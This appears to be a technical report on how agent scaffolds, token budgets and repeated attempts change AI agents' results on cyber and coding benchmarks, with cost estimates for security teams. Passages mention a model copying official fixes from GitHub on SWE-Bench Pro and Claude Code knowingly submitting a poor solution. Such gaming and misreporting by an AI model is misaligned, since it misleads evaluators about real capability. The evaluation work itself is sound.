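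The transcripts suggest another reason why the products had no lead. Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, recognised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually check on and redirect these products as they work. A test without a user may understate how well the products perform for an attentive analyst, but it is a fair guide to how they perform on jobs that a team leaves running overnight.

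On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long programming tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in the standard test scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The defender gap here would be −9.5 points. Changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference as changing the model, since six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard scaffold.

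Those scores predate *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The researchers also found that agents with internet access sometimes downloaded the official fix. One frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved, and it solved only 237 of them when the site was blocked. A scaffold with better web access could benefit from such a leak, so some of Claude Code's lead may not reflect better programming.

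In their October 2026 study, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the 642 remaining tasks in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Each model had one counted attempt and 50 minutes per task, with no internet access except to reach the model. Across the three agents, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest model, varied more, scoring 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-swe-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

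The scaffold had a clearer effect on cost for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Scores were so close to 100% that a scaffold could barely raise them, but the difference in Kimi K3's token use would still matter to a team that pays by the token.

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (May 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues found a similar difference in cost between the two best-known products, Claude Code and Codex. They ran one mid-range model, alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench tasks. In the main results, each product solved 15, but the runs cost $5,122 with Claude Code and $1,713 with Codex. CAI, a framework designed for security work, solved only 7.

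Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which had presented CAI as a practitioner-level tool, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But CAI was limited to 100 turns and a stated $10 per run, which may have lowered its score. The reported figures are also unreliable. CAI's total cost works out to $22 per task despite the cap. Claude Code solved 15 tasks according to the main results but 18 according to a later passage, and another scaffold's count changes from 10 to 17. The tie between Claude Code and Codex is therefore uncertain, and CAI's low score needs to be replicated.

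### What sets the size of the gap

Scaffolds have tended to matter less as models improved, though a very simple scaffold could also do well early on. On InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking tasks, a 2024 test reported 29%. EnIGMA, a specialised agent with interactive security tools, then reached 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024), from the research group Palisade, reported 95% using a plain agent with basic tools, a planning prompt and multiple attempts. The multiple attempts account for an unknown part of the improvement over EnIGMA, but the result showed that a low score did not mean the task needed an elaborate scaffold.

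*Cochise* (2026), which presents a simple scaffold for penetration testing, concludes from later experience that minimal scaffolds are enough for frontier models to compete, while smaller models do better with more structure when they attack several connected machines. Scores can also rise steeply between model generations. In Bouchari and colleagues' single-agent scaffold, GPT-4.1 solved 9 of 30 tasks and GPT-5 solved 19. The team took the common ceiling of 19 as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. Two months later, plain Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 92.3% of the full benchmark from which the team had drawn its tasks.

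Scaffolds can also hide how weak a model is. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied a task in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission with fixed code, and a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for Claude. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and graded the records against the correct ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. A buyer who chose the weaker model based on the first test and ran it in a general agent would have lost almost all of the performance measured in that test.

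The fit between model and scaffold matters too. On CyberGym, o4-mini scored 2.5% in OpenHands, partly because it kept stopping to ask a user for confirmation. In the study of 200 NYU challenges, using the same model as planner and worker beat pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. Fit may also explain why two specialised agents ranked differently in two papers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares the NYU CTF Bench scores from the agents' original papers, 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's three-agent design. But when *CTFusion* (2026) tested both agents with the same three models and up to three attempts, EnIGMA led every time, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. D-CIPHER's design is therefore probably not the whole reason for its earlier lead.

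Some tasks need capabilities that a prompt cannot supply. Bouchari and colleagues' agents sent requests one at a time, so they could not exploit flaws that depend on two requests arriving together. Claude Code could have used parallel agents, but it did not identify the need for them. The researchers also blamed the lack of a web browser for failures on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run malicious code. Yet Codex with GPT-5, without a dedicated browser component, succeeded in 72% of its runs on the 23 such tasks in the full XBOW set, so the missing browser may not have been the only obstacle.

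Access to the source code can matter more than how the agents are arranged. In David and Gervais's experiment, agents confirmed the right flaw in 67.0% of runs when they could read the code and 32.7% when they could not, a gap of 34.3 points. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was 27.5 points. Defenders usually have the code for software they wrote themselves, but often not for products they buy.

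Small gaps between agents are hard to detect because results vary from run to run. Pi solved 58 XBOW tasks in its first pass and 46 in its second, with the same model, settings and cap. In Dan and colleagues' runs, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, differences between scaffolds 0.3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. A team that tries two agents once each on a few dozen tasks could easily choose the worse one.

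## Token budgets

An agent's scaffold determines what the agent can do at each step, and its token budget limits how many steps it can take. Published cyber tests allow from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Reducing the budget to the bottom of that range lowers scores most on long hacking tasks. Scores on programming benchmarks also fall a lot at 1 million tokens, but budgets above the usual published level barely raise them.

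A budget of a few million tokens runs out sooner than one might expect because the usual count includes everything the model reads. At each step the model rereads the record of the attempt so far, so later steps use more tokens than earlier ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent on SWE-Bench Pro uses about 473,000 tokens in 50 steps and about 16 million, or 34 times as many, in 250.

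### What an agent does with more tokens

Suppose an agent is trying to break into a web application. On a small budget, it can test the most obvious weakness and perhaps one other. A larger budget lets it map the remaining pages and return to clues it passed over. If an exploit crashes the application without giving access, the agent can also read the error, work out which assumption was wrong and rewrite the exploit. If it has tokens left, it can restart the application and run the exploit again before reporting success.

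Older models gained little from larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that many models used to stop improving early because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from errors and planned badly over long stretches. Recent models can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, a change AISI dates to November 2025.

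AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the gains appear strongest where an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. They may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. If so, a long run should help a defender more with repairing code that has good tests than with deciding whether an odd login was an intrusion.

Very long attempts also have a limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares a coding agent's single long attempt with starting afresh several times and keeping the best answer. It rates solutions to optimisation problems on the Elo scale used in chess. Starting afresh raises the rating by a fixed amount each time the compute doubles, and after the first few compactions a single long attempt improved no faster than that. On one packing problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session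 by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. Three sessions also beat ten short ones by 355 points. These are contest problems, but a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would also go through many compactions.

### Success at every budget

A single score gives the result at one budget. A cumulative success curve gives it at every budget up to the cap. For run i, let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached its final score sᵢ, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for N runs as:

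Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

In an invented example, an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task with a cap of 50 million tokens. Seven runs succeed, after 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 40 million tokens, and each stops as soon as it succeeds. The other three use the full 50 million and fail. Lower caps would have given these results:

| Cap per run | S(t) | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
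| - | - | - | - |
| 2.5 million | 10% | 24.5 million | 24.5 million |
| 5 million | 50% | 43 million | 8.6 million |
| 10 million | 60% | 66 million | 11 million |
| 50 million | 70% | 216 million | 30.9 million |

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report 60% and couldn't tell the run that would succeed at 40 million from the three that never would. The curve is flat from 8 to 40 million tokens and then rises, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit.

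Based on the same curve, a security team limited to 2.5 million tokens per run should expect 10% rather than 70%, assuming the agent would work the same way under the lower cap. An agent told that it has few tokens might skip a check or submit early, which could raise or lower the score.

Evaluators often try to avoid choosing a budget by reporting the score at which performance levels off as the budget grows. METR (2026) points out that this score is undefined if performance never levels off. Evaluators can instead fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. That would suit a defender who has a specific task to complete, though there is no finite figure for a model that never reaches the target.

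Most published scores can't be placed on a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost cap.

### Hacking tasks up to 50 million tokens

For the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each ran frontier models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method so that the agents could continue past their context windows. Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones improved more.

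In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens would therefore raise the success rate about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, while using 1 million extra tokens instead of 25 million.

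Each halving of the token budget lowers the score by about the same number of points. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens is 2.3 doublings, so the 8% figure implies roughly 3.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a user limited to 2.5 million tokens would score about 15 points below the 50-million result. This is only an estimate, because the 8% counts tasks that could not be solved with fewer than 10 million tokens, and the average success rate could have changed by a different amount.

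AISI also writes that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens "might reach" 30% at 50 million. This is a hypothetical example, not a measured result. It would require a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget, which is steeper than the rough estimate above but possible on a set of hard tasks. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

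McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the work in June 2026 to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model used the same plain ReAct scaffold at high effort. The scaffold compacted the record at 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions per run, although a second model ended a run if the agent kept submitting the same answer. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

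The cyber curves came from tests AISI had already run, so they are not independent confirmation of the March study. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, made five runs on each of 71 CTFs with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the agents learned when they had found the right flag. To decide whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

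growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the paper treats anything below 1 as nearly flat. All ten models were above 1 at 50 million tokens. That threshold is low, however, because a model could pass it by gaining only 0.3 points from the last 25 million tokens. A security team would have no reason to buy them for so small a gain.

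Newer models gained more from each extra token once they had begun to solve tasks, so a low token cap understates their abilities more than it does those of older models. They also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. The regression implies that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on a CTF of average difficulty. A team with a small, fixed token budget can therefore still gain from a newer model. It should still test the newer model on its own work, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

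### Why the software curves flatten

Two findings about programming tasks seem to conflict. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done from a computer's command line. But McFadyen and colleagues, using the same data, found that going beyond the usual published budgets added almost nothing:

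| Benchmark | Usual published budget | Cap in the study | Gain beyond the usual budget |
| - | - | - | - |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The two findings cover different ranges of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain starting from the top of the usual range, which was 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. A budget of 1 million tokens is near the bottom of the range on both benchmarks, so the 25% figure covers the part where most of the improvement happens.

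The second comparison also covers a smaller increase in budget. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens is 3.3 doublings, but going from 7.3 million to 10 million on Terminal-Bench is less than half a doubling, and going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro is just under one. Per doubling, scores at the top of the curve rose by about 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI doesn't specify whether its 25% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score, but even the smaller reading gives a gain of about 4 points per doubling between 1 million and 10 million. Gains on Terminal-Bench were therefore slowing at 10 million tokens, while gains on SWE-Bench Pro had almost stopped by 30 million.

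The way the runs ended supports this. Without correctness feedback, 34% of Terminal-Bench runs used up the whole budget, against 8% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other runs ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, and more tokens would probably not have changed that answer. Faulty tasks may also have held the SWE-Bench Pro curve down, since a larger budget cannot help when a task's tests reject a correct answer. The models averaged 67% in a single run at the cap, on the version of the benchmark from before Dan and colleagues repaired it.

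A team that uses an agent to fix ordinary software problems would therefore lose little by stopping at the top of the usual range. If it stopped at 1 million tokens, it would lose roughly a fifth or more of the score it would get with 10 million. Stopping at the top of the range may lose more on much larger jobs. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

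### How the budget changes the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI mostly uses a threshold of 80%. It fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 80%. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

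In July 2026, AISI estimated the frontier 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Cutting the budget by 95% therefore shortened the horizon to about a seventh of its length at the frontier and a sixth for that model. A team using a frontier model that caps its runs at 2.5 million tokens and wants 80% reliability can plan around work that takes an expert about two hours, if the work resembles a CTF.

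A study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens and 3.1 hours with 2 million, so cutting the budget to a fifth shortened the horizon by more than two thirds. These figures can't be compared directly with AISI's because Lyptus used a lower success threshold.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI described its test suite in May 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon on that suite would be an extrapolation. AISI had also warned that the newest models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that it could not calculate a horizon for them.

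The strongest models sometimes needed far less than 50 million tokens even on long tasks. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A defender using either model could have kept to the cap on those five tasks without losing any successes, but one using GPT-5.5 might have wrongly concluded that the sixth was beyond the model's ability.

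The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A team that keeps its budget fixed will see its agents improve more slowly than headline results suggest.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

The horizon grows with the budget because longer tasks consume more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, and plotted the tokens it used against the time a human would need. The relationship was a power law:

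tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise considerably faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are at best a guide to the order of magnitude. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

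Because the law describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, a team that budgets by it will run out of tokens on many attempts. The law is still useful for spotting budgets that are far too small. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per expert hour. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, even a model with the skill to finish would have scored zero on completion.

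A partial attack can still be useful to a defender. AISI found in April 2026 that, with up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. A defender who ran such an attack on a copy of the company's own network could start repairs after the first few steps, so a score that counts only full takeovers exaggerates the loss from a small budget.

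According to McFadyen and colleagues, three of five models on this test were still improving at the token cap. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off because it lacked the ability to go further, while a newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off close to the end of the attack.

### What a success costs

Tokens per success is the total number of tokens used in all attempts divided by the number of successes. The invented example above shows why this figure tends to fall and then rise as the budget grows. At 2.5 million tokens, nine of the ten runs stop before succeeding, and their tokens are all counted against the one success. At 5 million, four more runs succeed, and the figure falls from 24.5 million tokens per success to 8.6 million. Beyond that, most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has taken a wrong approach or met a problem it can't solve.

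Raising the cap lowers the average number of tokens used per success only while each additional success takes fewer tokens than the current average. In the example, raising the cap from 5 million to 10 million tokens uses 23 million more tokens for one more success, well above the average of 8.6 million. AISI and Irregular found that tokens per success also fell and then rose on their difficult challenges, and they suggest that evaluators look for the cap at which this number is lowest.

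A defender's best budget is sometimes higher than the one with the lowest average cost per success. In the example, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens uses another 150 million tokens and yields one more success. Those extra tokens cost about $130 at the price AISI reported for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A bank would gladly pay $130 to find a serious flaw in its payment system, even though its average cost per success would nearly triple.

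Actual runs were cheap in the March study. With the 50-million-token cap, the average run cost AISI around $10, and no run reached $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. One could object that a security team can easily afford a $10 budget, so low-budget scores matter little in practice.

That objection is right for a single important system, but it weakens as the number of systems grows. Suppose a firm has 200 web applications and runs an agent five times on each. At $10 a run, one sweep costs $10,000, and weekly sweeps cost $520,000 a year. The $10 average comes from tasks that all contained a flaw, where finding the flag ended the run early. On an application without a flaw, the agent may use its full 50 million tokens, which would cost about $42 at the Opus price. Weekly sweeps could then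 cost up to $2.2 million a year, compared with about $110,000 under a 2.5-million-token cap. These figures exclude the time staff spend checking the reports.

A token budget constrains attackers less than defenders, because an attacker with 200 target applications can stop after breaking into one, while the defender has to keep paying for all 200. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost per success matters most where attackers can try many systems, retry without consequence and need only an occasional success.

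With a cheaper model, the same money buys more tokens. AISI estimated in July 2026 that a run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. A defender could run the cheap model on every system and use the expensive one only on the systems that matter most.

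The newest test cost considerably more than $10 a run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no way in planted on purpose. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

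GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs, but a spending cap of $168 would have stopped about half of them early. The same cap would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs. A firm that tests its network once a quarter could easily afford the full cost, but it could not get the same result with an ordinary subscription, because AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards off.

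## Repeated attempts and the need for a way to check answers

A team with a budget of 50 million tokens can give an agent one long attempt or divide the tokens among several shorter ones. A score such as pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, but a team gets the full benefit of repeated attempts only if it can tell which one succeeded.

### The mathematics of pass@k

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a particular task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

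pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding on all k attempts is pᵏ, which falls as k grows. An agent with a 50% chance per attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding all four times. The first figure applies to a tester who needs to break into a system once, and the second to a company that has an agent check its new code every night and needs it to succeed each time.

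Evaluators don't know p. They have n runs, of which c succeeded, and if they put c/n into the formula, the result is too low on average. Wei and colleagues use the standard estimator, from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, which gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. The simple formula gives 83.2% with a success rate of 30%. The estimated chance that three runs all succeed is 0.8%, because only one of the 120 possible groups of three contains no failures.

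The estimator works only when attempts are independent. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, so each attempt depended on earlier ones. They therefore had to count directly how many tasks the agent had solved by the kth attempt.

### What a second pass added

For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. They can't use the average success rate as p. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on the 104 XBOW web-hacking tasks, and it solved 70 (67.3%) in each pass. If Codex had the same 67.3% chance on every task, it would have solved about 93 in at least one pass (104 × (1 − 0.327²)) and about 47 in both. It actually solved 81 in at least one and 59 in both.

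| Model in Codex | Solved in each pass | Solved in both | Solved in either | Expected in either if all tasks were equally hard |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5 | 70 and 70 | 59 | 81 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 and 82 | 74 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 and 96 | 93 | 99 | 103 |

The shortfall arises because tasks differ in difficulty. A second attempt adds nothing on tasks the agent always solves or never solves. Suppose GPT-5 was certain to solve 48 of the tasks, had an even chance on each of another 44 and had no chance on the other 12. On average, it would then solve 70 tasks per pass, 59 in both passes and 81 in at least one, exactly as observed.

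Other mixtures fit almost as well. For example, an 88% chance on 76 tasks and a 12% chance on the other 28 give expected results that round to the same numbers. But ten passes would solve about 96 tasks under this mixture, compared with 92 under the first, and only under this one would further passes eventually solve all 104. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that two passes are too few to estimate the chances for individual tasks. A team whose agent has failed twice therefore can't tell from the XBOW results whether a third attempt is worth paying for.

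On some tasks, extra attempts soon stop helping. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One agent reproduced 56 in its first run and 52 in its second, for a combined total of 63 different flaws. If all the flaws had been equally hard for the agent, the combined total would have been about 79. A third run on the remaining flaws added one success, and further runs added none.

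Assuming that all problems are equally difficult overstates how many a model will solve, and the error grows with the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, solved an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. If the problems were equally difficult, that average would imply that the model solves 96% of them within ten attempts, but its success rates on the individual problems imply 61%. It almost never solved 44 of the problems.

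Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from switching to another model for some of the attempts. When Iyengar mixed Llama's answers with Gemma-7B's, the gain was 1.6 percentage points. It would have been about 5 if the models had failed independently.

### Recognising the right answer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the pass@k formula for independent attempts checked by an oracle, which always recognises a correct answer. On a capture-the-flag task, the stored flag is the oracle, and checking an answer takes no effort.

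Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity suits repeated attempts because success is usually obvious. An attacker who breaks into a database can see its contents. A defender testing whether an exploit works can also see the result, but much defensive work lacks such a clear signal.

A crash proves that an input made the program fail, but the team still has to establish why and whether an attacker could use it. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) studied agents on CyberGym tasks without giving them the usual description of the flaw, and counted a crash as a success even if it exposed a different flaw from the known one. That suits a search for any flaw, but a team confirming a particular bug report needs to know that the agent triggered the right one. Many flaws also cause no crash, such as a missing permission check that lets one customer of a web application read another's orders.

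Tests also check only part of what a repaired program might do. If a test fails before a patch and passes afterwards, the patch has fixed the case in the test, but a slightly different attack may still work. If nobody has reproduced a suspected flaw, an analyst may have to read the code. After an intrusion, an analyst has to compare the agent's account with the logs, some of which the attacker may have deleted. Ten accounts would give the analyst ten times as much to compare, and they could all be wrong.

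### Resubmitting with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much agents gain from submitting more than one answer in the same run. The agent could always refine its answer or try a different approach, but in runs without correctness feedback it learned only that its answer had been saved. The benchmarks included SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions).

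The gains below are the percentage-point increases from the first submission to the best result after any number of submissions. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones that use the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
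| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so agents could not just try each option. Feedback also significantly raised the final success rate on SWE-Bench Pro. The differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance.

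The gains without feedback are less encouraging than they look for a defender, who usually has no feedback. The grader could check every submission, and it credited a run if any of them was correct, even if the agent later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A team with no way to check answers would receive several without knowing which to use.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer, which they consider closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct patch kept it. This must refer to the last answer, since the first answers scored 12.7 points below the best. A team using an agent for ordinary programming could therefore let it revise its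 work and take the final version. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

On most benchmarks, agents gained little after the first few submissions. They made 90% of their total gain within three or four submissions on SWE-Bench Pro, and within three on HealthBench and FrontierMath. On Terminal-Bench, they needed five submissions to reach 90% with feedback and 14 without it.

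At the largest total budget, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark, but the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where each short attempt had 3 million tokens, was only 2.8 points. Splitting the budget helped on SWE-Bench Pro only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, and on Terminal-Bench only when it reached 5 to 10 million. Below those totals, one long attempt did better because each short one ran out of tokens too soon. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench with ten short attempts than with one long attempt.

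In these comparisons, a task again counts as solved if any answer was right. With ten separate attempts, someone has to choose among at least ten answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, poor choices could easily lower the score by more than the 2.8 points gained.

McFadyen and colleagues have no equivalent results for cybersecurity, because all their cyber curves came from runs with correctness feedback. The feedback may have made little difference on capture-the-flag tasks if the flags had a recognisable format. It would probably matter more in an investigation, where a wrong explanation can look as complete as the right one.

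### When every run brings false reports

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) recommends running a model several times because none of the models it tested gave consistent results over three runs. Each additional run can also produce more false reports. In an invented example, a program contains one serious flaw, and each run of an agent has a 20% chance of finding it. Each run also produces five false reports, all different, and an analyst needs half an hour to dismiss each one.

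| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | False reports | Time spent on false reports |
| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 5 | 67% | 25 | 12.5 hours |
| 10 | 89% | 50 | 25 hours |
| 20 | 99% | 100 | 50 hours |

A pass@10 score would include the 89% but not the analyst's 25 hours. Ten runs cost $100 at $10 each, which is about what AISI paid per run on its hacking tasks. The analyst's time costs $2,000 at $80 an hour, so a cheaper model would barely lower the total.

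Later runs also help less. The first run raises the chance of finding the flaw by 20 percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only 2.7, because by then the team has probably found it. Each run still adds five false reports. If the analyst reviews each run before starting the next and stops after finding the flaw, the average number of false reports falls from 50 to about 22, and the chance of success stays at 89%. A real team doesn't know how many flaws its program contains, so it can't be sure when to stop.

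The example is pessimistic in one respect, because real runs often repeat the same reports. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans reported 125 to 147 suspected bugs each but only 243 different ones in total, less than twice as many as any single scan.

A team might therefore keep only reports that appear in more than one run. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code scanners, gives some support for this. Across five runs, 85% of the findings that matched the company's own scanner appeared every time, compared with 14% of the others. But an unmatched finding may be a real flaw that the scanner missed. The rule also discards flaws that are hard to find. In the invented example, requiring the flaw to appear in at least two of the ten runs would lower the chance of catching it from 89% to 62%.

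### Checking reports by execution or with a second model

Running an exploit can remove most false reports before an analyst sees them. If an automatic test in the invented example rejected 90% of false reports and confirmed the real flaw 80% of the time, the analyst would have about 5 false reports to review after ten runs instead of 50, and the chance of a confirmed finding would fall only from 89% to 83%.

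The 83% figure assumes that the test has an independent chance of confirming the flaw each time the agent finds it. If the test always misses certain kinds of flaw, and 20% of serious flaws are of those kinds, the figure falls to 71%, and more runs could raise it to at most 80%. Some defenders can't use this check with their preferred model, because the released version of GPT-6 Astra refused at launch to write proof-of-concept exploits.

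A second model can check a report without running anything. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looked for programming errors that could trap an AI agent in an endless loop. A conventional scanner produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74, cutting the review work by 78%. People confirmed 68 of the 74 as real errors. Two repeat runs kept 64 and 60 of those 68. The researchers reviewed only the 74 candidates that GPT-5.5 kept, so they don't know how many real errors it threw away.

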